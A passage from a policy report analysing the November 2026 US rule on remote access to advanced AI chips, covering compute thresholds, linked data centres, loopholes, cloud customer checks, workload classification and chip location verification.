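- The goods are going to a data centre outside the United States.
- The data centre provides, or will provide, access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.
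- That access is "to or for" companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or Country Group D:5.
- The supplier has "knowledge" of this.

Country Group D:5 has 22 members. According to *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, the nationality of a customer's staff or founders does not matter. A Singaporean company founded by Chinese citizens is therefore outside the test unless it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a listed place.

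BIS allows no licence exceptions and reviews each application case by case. Case-by-case review is formally less strict than the presumption of denial that BIS applies to H200 sales to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, but BIS can still refuse every application.

Section 744.24 lacks the exemption, found in most American export rules, for foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts. Nobody can therefore avoid the rule by building American chips into a mostly foreign server.

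### How large a rental the threshold allows

National Law Review converts the threshold into hardware. A data centre exceeds it with 758 H100s (758 × 15,832 = 12,000,656) or 334 B200s (334 × 36,000 = 12,024,000). Four of Nvidia's 72-chip B200 racks stay below it, and a fifth exceeds it. The known Chinese rentals are far larger:

| Rental | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
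| 2,000 B200s in the Malaysian example | 72 million | 6 |
| INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Indonesia, if they match the B200 | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan | 540 million | 45 |

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. It is less than half of what one buyer could have imported each year without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule, and about one sixty-seventh of the capacity at which a cluster had to be reported under Executive Order 14110.

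How much a customer can do just below the threshold depends on how long it is willing to wait. Dividing 12,000,000 TPP by a bit length of 16 gives 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. If the chips achieve 40% of that speed, the time needed to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations is:

10^25 ÷ (7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4) = 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 386 days

Training with 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation would halve this. A developer that spent a year on one training run would probably release a model well behind its rivals', so the threshold keeps leading-edge training out of reach at a single small site. It still allows much other work. The same chips could match the computation of the whole Covenant-72B training run in about 19 days, and fine-tuning an existing model often takes far less computation.

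The threshold applies to capacity, not total work done. A Chinese company that rents 5,000 B200s for a weekend exceeds it 15-fold, but at 40% utilisation performs only about 8 × 10^23 operations. If it rents 333 B200s for a year, it stays within the threshold and at the same utilisation performs about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, 12 times as many. A limit on chip-hours would correct this, but a supplier cannot know at delivery how long each future customer will rent the chips.

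It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all restricted customers together, as AnJie Broad points out. Suppose a data centre rents 100 B200s to each of four Chinese start-ups. Each has 3.6 million TPP, well below the limit, but their combined 14.4 million exceeds it. WilmerHale describes the calculation as covering the access that restricted companies receive, which suggests a combined total. That is probably the better reading, because otherwise a single data centre could supply a total of 30,000 B200s to a hundred Chinese companies without a licence. Under that reading, however, an operator's sale to one customer can create a licence requirement for its business with the others.

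### Linked data centers

An operator might try to stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among several sites. BIS therefore adds up the access provided across "linked data centers", which are separate sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". The definition includes "digitally-linked infrastructure, not just physically-linked infrastructure", so sites can count as linked without a private cable between them.

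If the Singaporean operator puts 200 B200s in Malaysia and 200 in Thailand, each site provides 7.2 million TPP. If one scheduling system assigns the Chinese customer's jobs to whichever site has free chips and keeps copies of the customer's data at both, the sites are probably linked, and the total is 14.4 million TPP. If the operator runs them as two independent cloud regions, the sites are probably not linked. AnJie Broad points out that common ownership alone does not link them.

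The definition suits training across several sites better than older definitions of a cluster, which set minimum network speeds. But without a minimum speed, the test depends on how the operator configures its software, which an outsider cannot see from the building. An operator could also switch off automatic load-balancing between sites and argue that the sites no longer work as a whole. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves restricted customers from the rest.

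### Changes of use and existing customers

Section 744.24 treats a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" as an in-country transfer, so the rule still applies when an operator finds new customers long after the chips were delivered. If an operator imports 2,000 B200s for a Malaysian bank, it needs a licence to rent them to the Chinese company after the bank leaves, even though the chips have not moved. The same applies if the operator bought the chips second-hand and had nothing to do with the original export.

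A supplier that ships without a licence must notify the recipient that later use for restricted customers needs BIS's permission, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). The notice makes it harder for a foreign operator to claim that it did not know it needed permission.

Operators that were already serving restricted companies before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. AnJie Broad stresses that the operator must have the licence by then, not merely have applied. Otherwise the operator will "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS does not define the "significant" amount of computing power that triggers this duty, though it apparently means the 12,000,000 TPP threshold.

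BIS does not specify which existing prohibition an operator would break by missing the deadline. If the Chinese company has rented the same 2,000 chips since 2025, the operator has not shipped anything or changed how it uses them. AnJie Broad thinks BIS might still treat continued service as an unauthorised change of use and impose fines. BIS's wording suggests the more practical sanction of refusing the operator its next shipment of chips, which may be a more serious threat to a growing cloud company than fines.

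Goods in transit receive separate relief. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) explains that shipments already aboard a carrier on 19 November could proceed under the old rules if they arrived by 21 December.

### When a data centre will not answer

A supplier normally avoids liability under an end-use control if it neither knew nor had good reason to suspect how the buyer would use the goods, so it may prefer not to ask. Section 744.24 removes most of the advantage of not asking. BIS expects the supplier to obtain information about the data centre's own checks on its customers, including whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls those customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

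In the Malaysian example, suppose Nvidia's distributor asks the operator who will use the next 2,000 chips, and the operator replies that its customer list is confidential. The distributor must then press for more information, apply for a licence or abandon the sale. In this way, the United States obtains information from a Malaysian data centre through a supplier the data centre needs, without sending an inspector.

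The ownership questions cover more than the licence requirement, which depends on headquarters. BIS wants to prevent companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". If a Chinese developer moves its headquarters to Singapore but a company in Beijing still controls it, the questions should reveal the connection. They should also reveal a Chinese investor with a 10% stake, but that stake alone would not make the customer a restricted company.

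The penalties are large enough to make suppliers careful. AnJie Broad gives the maximum civil fine as $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, 758 H100s cost roughly $24 million, so a supplier that sold them without a required licence could face a fine of about $47 million. Wilful violators also risk criminal fines and up to 20 years in prison. A customer does not commit a violation just by renting the chips, but may be liable if it gives false information about its identity or purpose.

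### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement in section 744.24 does not apply if the restricted company uses the computing power only for a commercial recommender system. BIS defines this as a tool "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for sorting or recommending things such as goods and videos. A tool that suggests products in an online shop qualifies, but a system that generates text, images, video or software does not, even if it also makes recommendations.

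To use the exemption, someone in the supply chain has to report to BIS the names of the restricted companies, the total TPP provided to them, and evidence that they use it only for recommendations. BIS considers recommendation systems less of a threat to national security. The exemption also avoids disrupting the shopping and video apps that Chinese companies run for users around the world.

ByteDance's case shows how difficult the word "exclusively" could be to apply. The company uses a great deal of computing power to choose videos for TikTok users, but it has also reportedly trained language models in Southeast Asia. If it ranked videos on a rented cluster by day and trained a chatbot there at night, the cluster would not qualify for the exemption. If it used separate clusters, the exemption would cover the one that ranked videos, whatever its size. Those chips could train a model just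 as well, so the exemption depends on someone noticing if ByteDance switched them to another task.

### Licences for five countries

The third requirement depends mainly on where the chips are going. Since 19 November, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within these countries. BIS considers the risk of smuggling and other diversion there unacceptably high. The buyer's intended use and the size of the order do not matter, so the Singaporean operator would need a licence to bring a single B200 into Malaysia for a local hospital.

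This provision has a large exception for American companies. It requires no licence if the final recipient or user, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States. The supplier must instead send BIS a monthly report on each shipment. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the reports cover the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional users, the products, their TPP and quantity, and the date. Suppliers had to file the first reports by 1 December.

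Microsoft could therefore import 10,000 B200s into Malaysia without a five-country licence, while its Singaporean competitor would have to apply. If Microsoft then rented 2,000 of them to the Chinese company, it would need a licence under section 744.24, which has no exception for American operators. The provisions differ because BIS trusts an American company not to let the hardware be diverted to China, but still wants to decide whether a Chinese customer may use it.

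Both requirements can apply to the same deal. An operator in Malaysia that stays below 12,000,000 TPP for Chinese customers still needs permission to import its chips. BIS reviews these applications case by case, and considers how effective the host country's export controls are and how well its officials cooperate. BIS can also use the applications to ask about customers below the size threshold.

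The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the measures the department may take if a government tolerates evasion, including import restrictions and a worse status under American export controls.

The rule also makes it harder for restricted companies to design their own AI chips and have a foreign foundry produce them. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. The rule removes some of the ways to rebut this presumption if the designer or its ultimate parent is based in China, one of the five countries or certain other places. Without this provision, a Chinese company that could no longer rent Nvidia's chips might have ordered substitutes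 from a foreign foundry.

### Rentals that remain possible

The most obvious gap is within the United States. BIS controls chips when they leave the country and when someone transfers them abroad, and neither control applies to a chip that stays in Texas. The Chinese company could therefore rent 2,000 B200s there without a licence under section 744.24. Other laws, such as sanctions and controls on military uses, might still stop particular customers. Either version of the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS close this gap.

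A company that wants to stay in Southeast Asia could rent from several unrelated operators. It would need at least seven, with about 286 chips at each, to obtain 2,000 B200s without exceeding the threshold at any of them. If it combined the chips using a method such as DiLoCo, it could reach 10^25 operations in about 64 days, plus any time lost to slow connections. Renting 1,000 chips at a site in Malaysia and 500 each at sites in Thailand and Indonesia would exceed the threshold at all three.

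The seven sites are probably not "linked data centers", because BIS's definition concerns the networks between data centres. BIS could argue that the customer's software links the sites, since they exchange updates and work on one model. The operators could answer that they share nothing, and that any two data centres with internet connections could be combined in this way. Even if BIS were right, a supplier to one site would be unlikely to know about the other six. MIRI's draft treaty, which covers chips joined to perform workloads together, would fit this case better.

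Such a plan faces practical obstacles. To avoid the 2023 test, the customer would have to keep its share of each site's computing power at or below half. In the five listed countries, the customer would also need operators that already had spare chips, had obtained import licences or were American. Seven contracts are harder to arrange and hide than one, and an investigator who compared the operators' customer lists would find the same company on all of them.

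Using a non-Chinese intermediary is a less promising way around the rule, because the restriction can depend on which company will benefit from the training run as well as on who signs the contract. BIS states in the preamble that the restriction can apply when a customer from elsewhere trains a model for a restricted company, helps to train one, or is "providing SI models to a D:5 company". If the Chinese developer paid a Malaysian company to rent the 2,000 B200s and train a model to its specifications, the operator would still need a licence as long as it knew who the model was for.

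Read literally, it could cover much more. Suppose a Singaporean start-up trains a general-purpose chatbot on 400 B200s and sells subscriptions to thousands of businesses, including one in Shanghai. The start-up is providing a model to a Chinese company, but few would say it trained the model for that company. The preamble's phrase sets no minimum share of the customer's business, unlike the 50% in BIS's reading of the 2023 test. BIS could clarify that the intermediary must be training or running the model mainly for restricted companies. Until it does, a cautious operator may turn away developers with any Chinese customers.

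Flying engineers to the data centre is unlikely to avoid the rule either. The threshold applies to a data centre that provides "access" to computing power, and the quoted text does not require the access to be remote. The Chinese engineers who carried hard drives to Malaysia in 2025 would probably count as having access even if they logged in from a desk beside the servers. The rule is harder to evade this way than the two remote access bills in Congress.

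### The dispute over BIS's authority

The Export Control Reform Act does not list remote access among the activities that BIS may control, and Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would add it. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose the whole rule without that change. It notes that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it believed it needed the extra power. Critics can also cite BIS's advisory opinions on cloud computing. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) observes that licences now depend on services provided through the use of items, which is close to what BIS had said it did not regulate.

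BIS's best answer is that it still regulates hardware. Section 744.24 is an end-use control, and BIS has long required licences for ordinary goods when the exporter knows someone will use them for missiles or chemical weapons. Such a requirement controls the goods without regulating missile-building as a service. By the same reasoning, BIS can refuse to let a chip leave the United States if the buyer plans to use it for a restricted company's computing. AnJie Broad likewise notes that the rule takes the chip's export or transfer as its legal starting point and reaches the rental indirectly.

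BIS had also begun to attach conditions on remote use to chip sales. Under its January 2026 policy on chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register (2026), the final recipient must screen its customers and prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. A condition on one licence is narrower than a worldwide requirement, but both rest on the idea that BIS may ask who will use the chips before it allows their export. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the interim final rule narrows BIS's earlier position on cloud computing without fully overturning it.

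The strength of BIS's case therefore depends on what has happened to the chips:

| Situation | Event BIS can rely on | Strength of its claim |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier ships new chips to Malaysia, knowing that a Chinese company will rent them | An export for a prohibited use | Strong |
| The operator switches chips in Malaysia from a local bank to a Chinese company | A change of end use within Malaysia | Arguable |
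| The operator continues a Chinese company's existing rental | None, unless the original shipment was illegal | Weak |

In the middle case, BIS has a stronger argument if it relies on a change of use rather than a change of user. A change of user is hard to fit into the definition of an in-country transfer, because the new user is in China. The computing takes place in Malaysia, so BIS can argue that the change of use happens there. A critic would reply that the chips are still computing for whoever pays, as before, and that only the customer has changed. If a court accepted that reply, BIS would have little control over chips it had already allowed to be exported.

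The last case helps explain why BIS's new reading of the 2023 test matters. If the test always covered customers with over half of a data centre's computing power, BIS can treat the original shipment as illegal without needing a new event. But American courts can overturn a penalty when an agency failed to give fair notice of what it prohibited, and an operator that relied on 14 years of contrary advice when it signed its contract would have a good argument that it lacked such notice. The 2023 test does not help BIS with customers that have less than half of the computing power.

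A company would also find it hard to challenge the rule itself, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's actions from the judicial review that usually applies to federal agencies. It would probably have to show that BIS had clearly exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution, which is much harder than showing that BIS made a poor decision. Many operators will also hesitate to sue the agency that decides on their next chip licence.

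The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale sees the announcement as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about issuing the rule. The rule's origin probably matters more for its enforcement than for its legality, since the officials who review licences and investigate violations work for BIS, which disclaimed authorship.

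No lawsuit against the rule was publicly known by early December 2026, and BIS had not published guidance on the open questions. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the size threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be important issues. BIS could settle those in a revised rule. But existing providers need their licences by 17 February, so they may have to decide whether to drop their Chinese customers before they know how BIS will respond.

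## Identifying customers and their workloads

A rule about remote users works only if someone knows who they are and how much computing power they use. Under the US rule of November 2026, suppliers have to ask foreign data centres how those centres check their customers, so the rule depends on what the data centres can find out. An operator can learn a lot from its own bills and meters, but it has more trouble finding out who controls a customer or what the same customer rents elsewhere.

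### Cloud providers as intermediaries

Governments already require banks to check their customers' identities, keep records and stop illicit payments. Heim and colleagues want cloud providers to have similar duties towards customers who use enough computing power to train the most advanced models. Providers would verify each customer's identity, record how much computing power it rented, and check that the machines were doing what the customer had declared. They would limit or cut off access for customers who broke the rules. Providers could report to the government only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, so officials would not see everyone's usage.

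The proposal is practical because providers already have most of the information, as this summary of Heim and colleagues' findings shows:

| Information | Do providers have it? | What it reveals | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who the customer claims to be | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours rented | Yes, for billing | The most computation the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
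| Power use and traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Which servers work together, and on what kind of job | Partly, with a loss of efficiency |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | Some do | How much computation the customer actually did | Partly, with a loss of efficiency |
| Code, training data and model | No | Exactly what the customer is training | Providers do not normally look |

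A provider can easily suspend an account, but it cannot block one particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. Some recent chips can run a program in a sealed area that even the provider cannot read, and can certify facts about the program, such as which safety test a developer ran. Heim and colleagues think this could eventually allow more detailed checks, but nobody had yet proved it in commercial use when they wrote.

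The proposal is weakest for developers that own their data centres, because they would be checking themselves. Heim and colleagues suggest inspections and whistleblower protections in those cases.

### Working out what a customer is doing

In the Malaysian example, the operator's bill would show that one customer had rented 2,000 networked B200s for 64 days. That is enough for a large training run, but the customer could also have used the chips to serve a chatbot to millions of people.

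Network traffic helps to distinguish training a model from running a chatbot service. In training, servers exchange large amounts of data with each other in a regular rhythm, but little with the outside world. A chatbot service receives a constant stream of requests from the internet, and its activity rises and falls with the number of users.

The operator can also estimate the total amount of computation, which Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. The simplest method is the hardware formula in the European Commission's guidelines, which assumes a rate of use. A better one replaces the assumption with readings from the chips. For 16-bit numbers, the two could give these results:

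- At an assumed 40% of peak speed, the rental comes to about 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk.
- If the readings show that the chips averaged only 30%, the total is about 7.5 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

If the customer trained several models in that time, records of which servers exchanged data would help the operator to separate the jobs.

Heim and colleagues suggest that providers concentrate on customers whose hardware could handle a very large training run. Those customers would declare what they were doing, software would compare the declaration with the machines' activity, and a person would investigate any mismatch. Heim and colleagues cite an earlier classifier that recognised AI jobs with 95% accuracy, but warn that a 5% error rate may still be too high if each mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

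### Newer tests of workload classification

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested a classifier that uses nine readings Nvidia chips provide once a second, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, without reading the customer's code or data. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, including the B200, and the classifier told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy.

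The method works because training a model takes more computation than using it. During training, the chips process each piece of text and then work backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust it. The backward step takes about twice as much computation as the forward one, so training on a given amount of text uses roughly three times as much energy as running the finished model on it.

The classifier recognised 98.9% of training workloads but mistook 3.1% of other workloads for training, which would still produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large customers, 50 of whom are training models. The classifier would correctly flag 49 of them, along with about 29 of the other 950, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong. The provider could ask all 78 flagged customers for an explanation, but it should not cut anyone off on this evidence alone.

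Accuracy also fell when Rahman and Tajdari disguised the training, dropping to 43% in the worst case, which involved a disguise the classifier had not seen before. Disguised training was much easier to detect when it ran across several chips, with accuracy of 99.6% or better. That is encouraging for large runs, but the biggest machine they tested had eight chips, and the Malaysian rental would fill 250 machines of that size.

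These readings are useful only if the operator reports them honestly. A customer who rents machines usually can't change the operator's readings, but the operator can if it wants to deceive a regulator. An operator that depends heavily on one customer, as DayOne does, would have a strong reason not to report that customer.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tried to remove the need to trust the operator. They clamped a probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 and recorded the current in five-second samples. Their classifier used these samples to distinguish training, the use of finished models and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. It also detected most of the training they had tried to disguise, and the disguises slowed that training by 28% to 69%.

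An inspector would have to install such probes and probably keep people on site, which requires the host state's consent. Gargiulo and Kulp also tested only one chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses building the meter into the chip, which would count its own operations and help classify its workloads. A regulator could then be more confident that a report came from that chip.

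All these methods assume that training looks different from using a finished model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this difference may shrink. Reinforcement learning already causes difficulty, because most of the machines only produce attempts at problems, which is the same kind of work as answering users' questions. A classifier that looked at one chip at a time would probably not recognise that those machines were being used for training.

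### The 2024 proposal for American cloud companies

In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud infrastructure (IaaS) providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers (Arnold & Porter, 2024). President Biden's Executive Order 14110 extended the requirement to foreign resellers and added a requirement to report foreigners who train large AI models. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed a rule to carry out both orders.

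Under the proposal, each provider would have had to collect customers' names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and internet addresses. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* adds that providers would also have had to identify foreign owners who held at least 25% of a customer or had substantial control over it. If a provider could not verify someone's identity, it would have had to take steps such as monitoring or closing the account. According to Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2024), providers could have supplied a foreign reseller only if they made all reasonable efforts to ensure that it complied too.

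The proposal covered small customers as well as large ones, so a foreigner who rented one virtual machine for a personal website would have needed an identity check. The trade group i2Coalition (2024) expressed "grave concerns" about the effect on internet companies and on people who value the privacy of their personal and commercial information. Heim and colleagues' narrower plan avoids most of this problem because very few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model.

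The proposal would also have missed most of the known Chinese rentals, because it applied only to American providers and their resellers. A Chinese company that rented Google's servers in Singapore would have had to identify itself, but the Singaporean operator in the Malaysian example owns its chips, so it would not have had to check its customers' identities.

BIS did not finalise the rule before Biden left office. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed it as a proposal in March 2025, and in April 2026 ChinaTalk was calling for the government to implement it. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, removing the instruction behind the reports on AI training. The instruction to verify customers' identities came from Trump's 2021 order, so that part of the rule would be easier to revive.

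### Remote users in the January 2026 rule

In January 2026 BIS made information about remote users a condition of some chip sales. The rule concerns exports to China and Macau of chips no more powerful than roughly Nvidia's H200. To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter must give BIS:

- a description of how the buyer checks its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access;
- a list of intended IaaS customers that are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there;
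- confirmation that no prohibited user, such as a military-intelligence agency or a company on the US Entity List of restricted parties, will have remote access.

If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will not transfer the weights of models trained on them to users it has not disclosed to BIS. This condition still applies after the rental ends. However, a cloud company does not normally see its customers' weights and cannot stop customers from copying them, so it would have to rely on promises in its contracts.

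The buyer knows its customers best, but it may not report them accurately because it wants the chips. BIS says it will routinely check the accuracy of exporters' certifications, but it cannot enter a data centre in China without Beijing's consent. It expected the rule to add about 100 applications a year and 28.3 hours of paperwork in total. That is about 17 minutes per application, which is enough time to fill in a form but not to investigate the owners of a long list of cloud customers.

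The rule has also had little chance to be tested. Eastland reports that Nvidia told investors in November 2026 that it had stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

### Hidden owners, resellers and split rentals

An identity check can be accurate and still fail to identify the real customer. The Chinese developer whose engineers carried hard drives to Malaysia in 2025 rented through a Malaysian company, whose local directors could have shown genuine passports. The data centre's operator knew who the real customer was, because it had suggested the arrangement. Better identity checks would not have helped unless someone could also punish the operator for ignoring what it knew.

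Heim and colleagues recommend that honest operators use the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky customers, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's owners. These checks would cost too much to run on every cloud account, but are reasonable for a customer that spends tens of millions of dollars.

If an operator sells 2,000 chips' worth of capacity to a reseller, its billing records show the reseller, and the final users may change without the operator's knowledge. A rule can require the reseller to make the same checks and pass on the results, but this works only if the operator can audit the reseller or stop supplying it.

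A customer may also rent from several providers, each of which sees only its own part of the workload. Heim and colleagues argue that the largest training runs are hard to split this way. A customer whose run is ten times the reporting threshold would need more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each one, and few companies have enough chips to take part. The argument is weaker for a run that only just exceeds the threshold, because it needs far fewer providers.

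Providers could find many rentals split between them by comparing records, but competitors that share customer lists may break competition law or reveal trade secrets. Heim and colleagues want a secure way to exchange only the necessary information. Providers could instead report to a government office, which would add up each customer's total. For accurate totals, the office would still need reliable ownership checks to show, for example, that a customer in Kuala Lumpur and another in Singapore had the same parent company.

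Foreign privacy law is another obstacle. European courts have twice struck down agreements that let companies transfer personal data from the EU to the United States, and Heim and colleagues expect similar challenges to American reporting rules for cloud customers. They suggest that providers could report customers in allied countries to those countries' governments, which would share some of the information with the US government. This might work for customers in Germany or Japan, but not for those in China.

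BIS also has limited capacity to use the information. Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that BIS is already overstretched by checking compliance with its hardware controls. Providers would therefore have to do most of the work at their own expense, and they might lose customers. Tan suggests strict checks for companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, with an audit when a customer exceeds a set amount of computing power. This seems more realistic than collecting reports on every foreign account, because BIS would not have time to read them all.

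### Checking where a chip is

Location verification is a way to find out whether someone has moved a chip to a forbidden country. One method uses the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

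maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip over fibre and receives a reply after 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one may be due to congestion or an indirect cable route rather than distance. The method therefore needs trusted servers fairly close to the data centres. It also cannot always show which side of a border a chip is on. A 2-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore rules out China, but the chip could be in Singapore, the Malaysian state of Johor or the Indonesian island of Batam.

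The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location check on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. Manufacturers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

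The committee's version would let Commerce choose on-site audits instead of signals from the chip, and accept security practices that companies already follow. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits without requiring surprise ones, so a smuggler with enough warning could prepare for them. Commerce could fix this by requiring short-notice visits when it writes the regulations. The version Rehman quotes applies to chips that are exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country, so it seems to leave out chips that stay where they are already installed.

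The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's staff apparently disagreed in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm Foster's account.

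Like the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act received its final approval for inclusion in the annual defence bill on 3 December 2026. Eastland reports that the Act changed little. The approval made it likely to become law, though Congress still had to vote on the defence bill.

Location verification would not identify a remote user. The 2,000 B200s in Malaysia would pass every location check even though engineers in China use them, because the chips are where the operator said they would be. If the act makes smuggling harder, Chinese companies may rent more chips abroad instead.

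Location data would still help investigators to distinguish smuggling from renting, which is a central question in the Megaspeed case.

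## Competing claims of host, operator and chip-supplying states

Three governments are investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and each is applying its own law. According to Global News, Singapore is looking into "potential false declarations" about servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. Malaysia is checking whether anyone re-exported the chips and whether its law allowed that. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into possible breaches of American export controls. The company could have broken one of these laws while complying with the others.

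A data centre can fall under several states' laws even when nobody suspects a crime. In the Malaysian example, Malaysian, Singaporean and American rules all affect the rental. Chinese data law also applies to data the customer sends from China, and the EU AI Act applies to the finished model if the customer sells it in Europe. The operator can usually comply with all of these laws by following the strictest, but it faces serious problems when one state requires something that another forbids.

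### What American companies operate abroad

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how often the operator's nationality gives a foreign government a claim over a data centre. In 2024 they searched for projects in 193 countries by asking Perplexity, an AI search tool, about each country's "sovereign compute projects" and partnerships with large companies to build them. They then reviewed the news reports and announcements by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with a total reported investment of $360 billion. Most projects did not publish their chip counts, so the survey uses investment to approximate computing capacity.

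| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including in China | 8% | 5% | About 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | About 0% | About 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies account for so much of the investment because they tend to run the expensive projects. To estimate how much of the world's computing capacity the United States could claim jurisdiction over, Richardson and colleagues start from an estimate that 54% of it is on American soil. They then add the American-operated share of the rest:

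0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

The result is 76%, or 80% with the figure for AI projects. Richardson and colleagues conclude that operators may be the most far-reaching American lever after chip export controls. They add that a government can give an operator orders about chips it has already installed, which is where export controls are weakest.

Several of the inputs are unreliable. The 54% comes from a count of hyperscale data centres, the very large sites of the biggest cloud and internet companies, so it does not cover all computing capacity. The investment figures include land and buildings as well as chips. They also give planned sites the same weight as working ones, although 30% of the Malaysian projects had reported setbacks such as delays or cancellations. The 48% depends on none of the unidentified operators being American. If they all were, the American share of foreign investment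 would be 84% and the total would be 93%.

Even so, 80% is a plausible figure for AI. Epoch AI puts 72% of AI compute in the United States and about 18% in third countries. If American companies operate 56% of the compute in third countries, that adds about 10 percentage points, for a total of 82%.

The larger problem is that the United States has the weakest claim over operators in many of the cases that worry it most. Most of the known Chinese rentals are with non-American operators, and the survey ended in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent construction in Johor.

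Richardson and colleagues infer that building data centres at home does not guarantee other governments digital sovereignty. They estimate that foreign companies operate 53% of the investment, but this counts Chinese companies' projects inside China as foreign. Without those projects, the figure is about 49%. A host state keeps its powers over a foreign operator, so Malaysia can inspect a Microsoft data centre as readily as a Malaysian one. But the operator may also receive orders from another government. Oracle cancelled its lease to Tencent after US officials expressed concern, even though the chips were in Indonesia.

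### The CLOUD Act as a precedent

The United States already uses operators to obtain data stored abroad. In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin. Microsoft refused, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the law behind the warrant did not apply outside the United States. The dispute had reached the Supreme Court when Congress settled it in March 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act.

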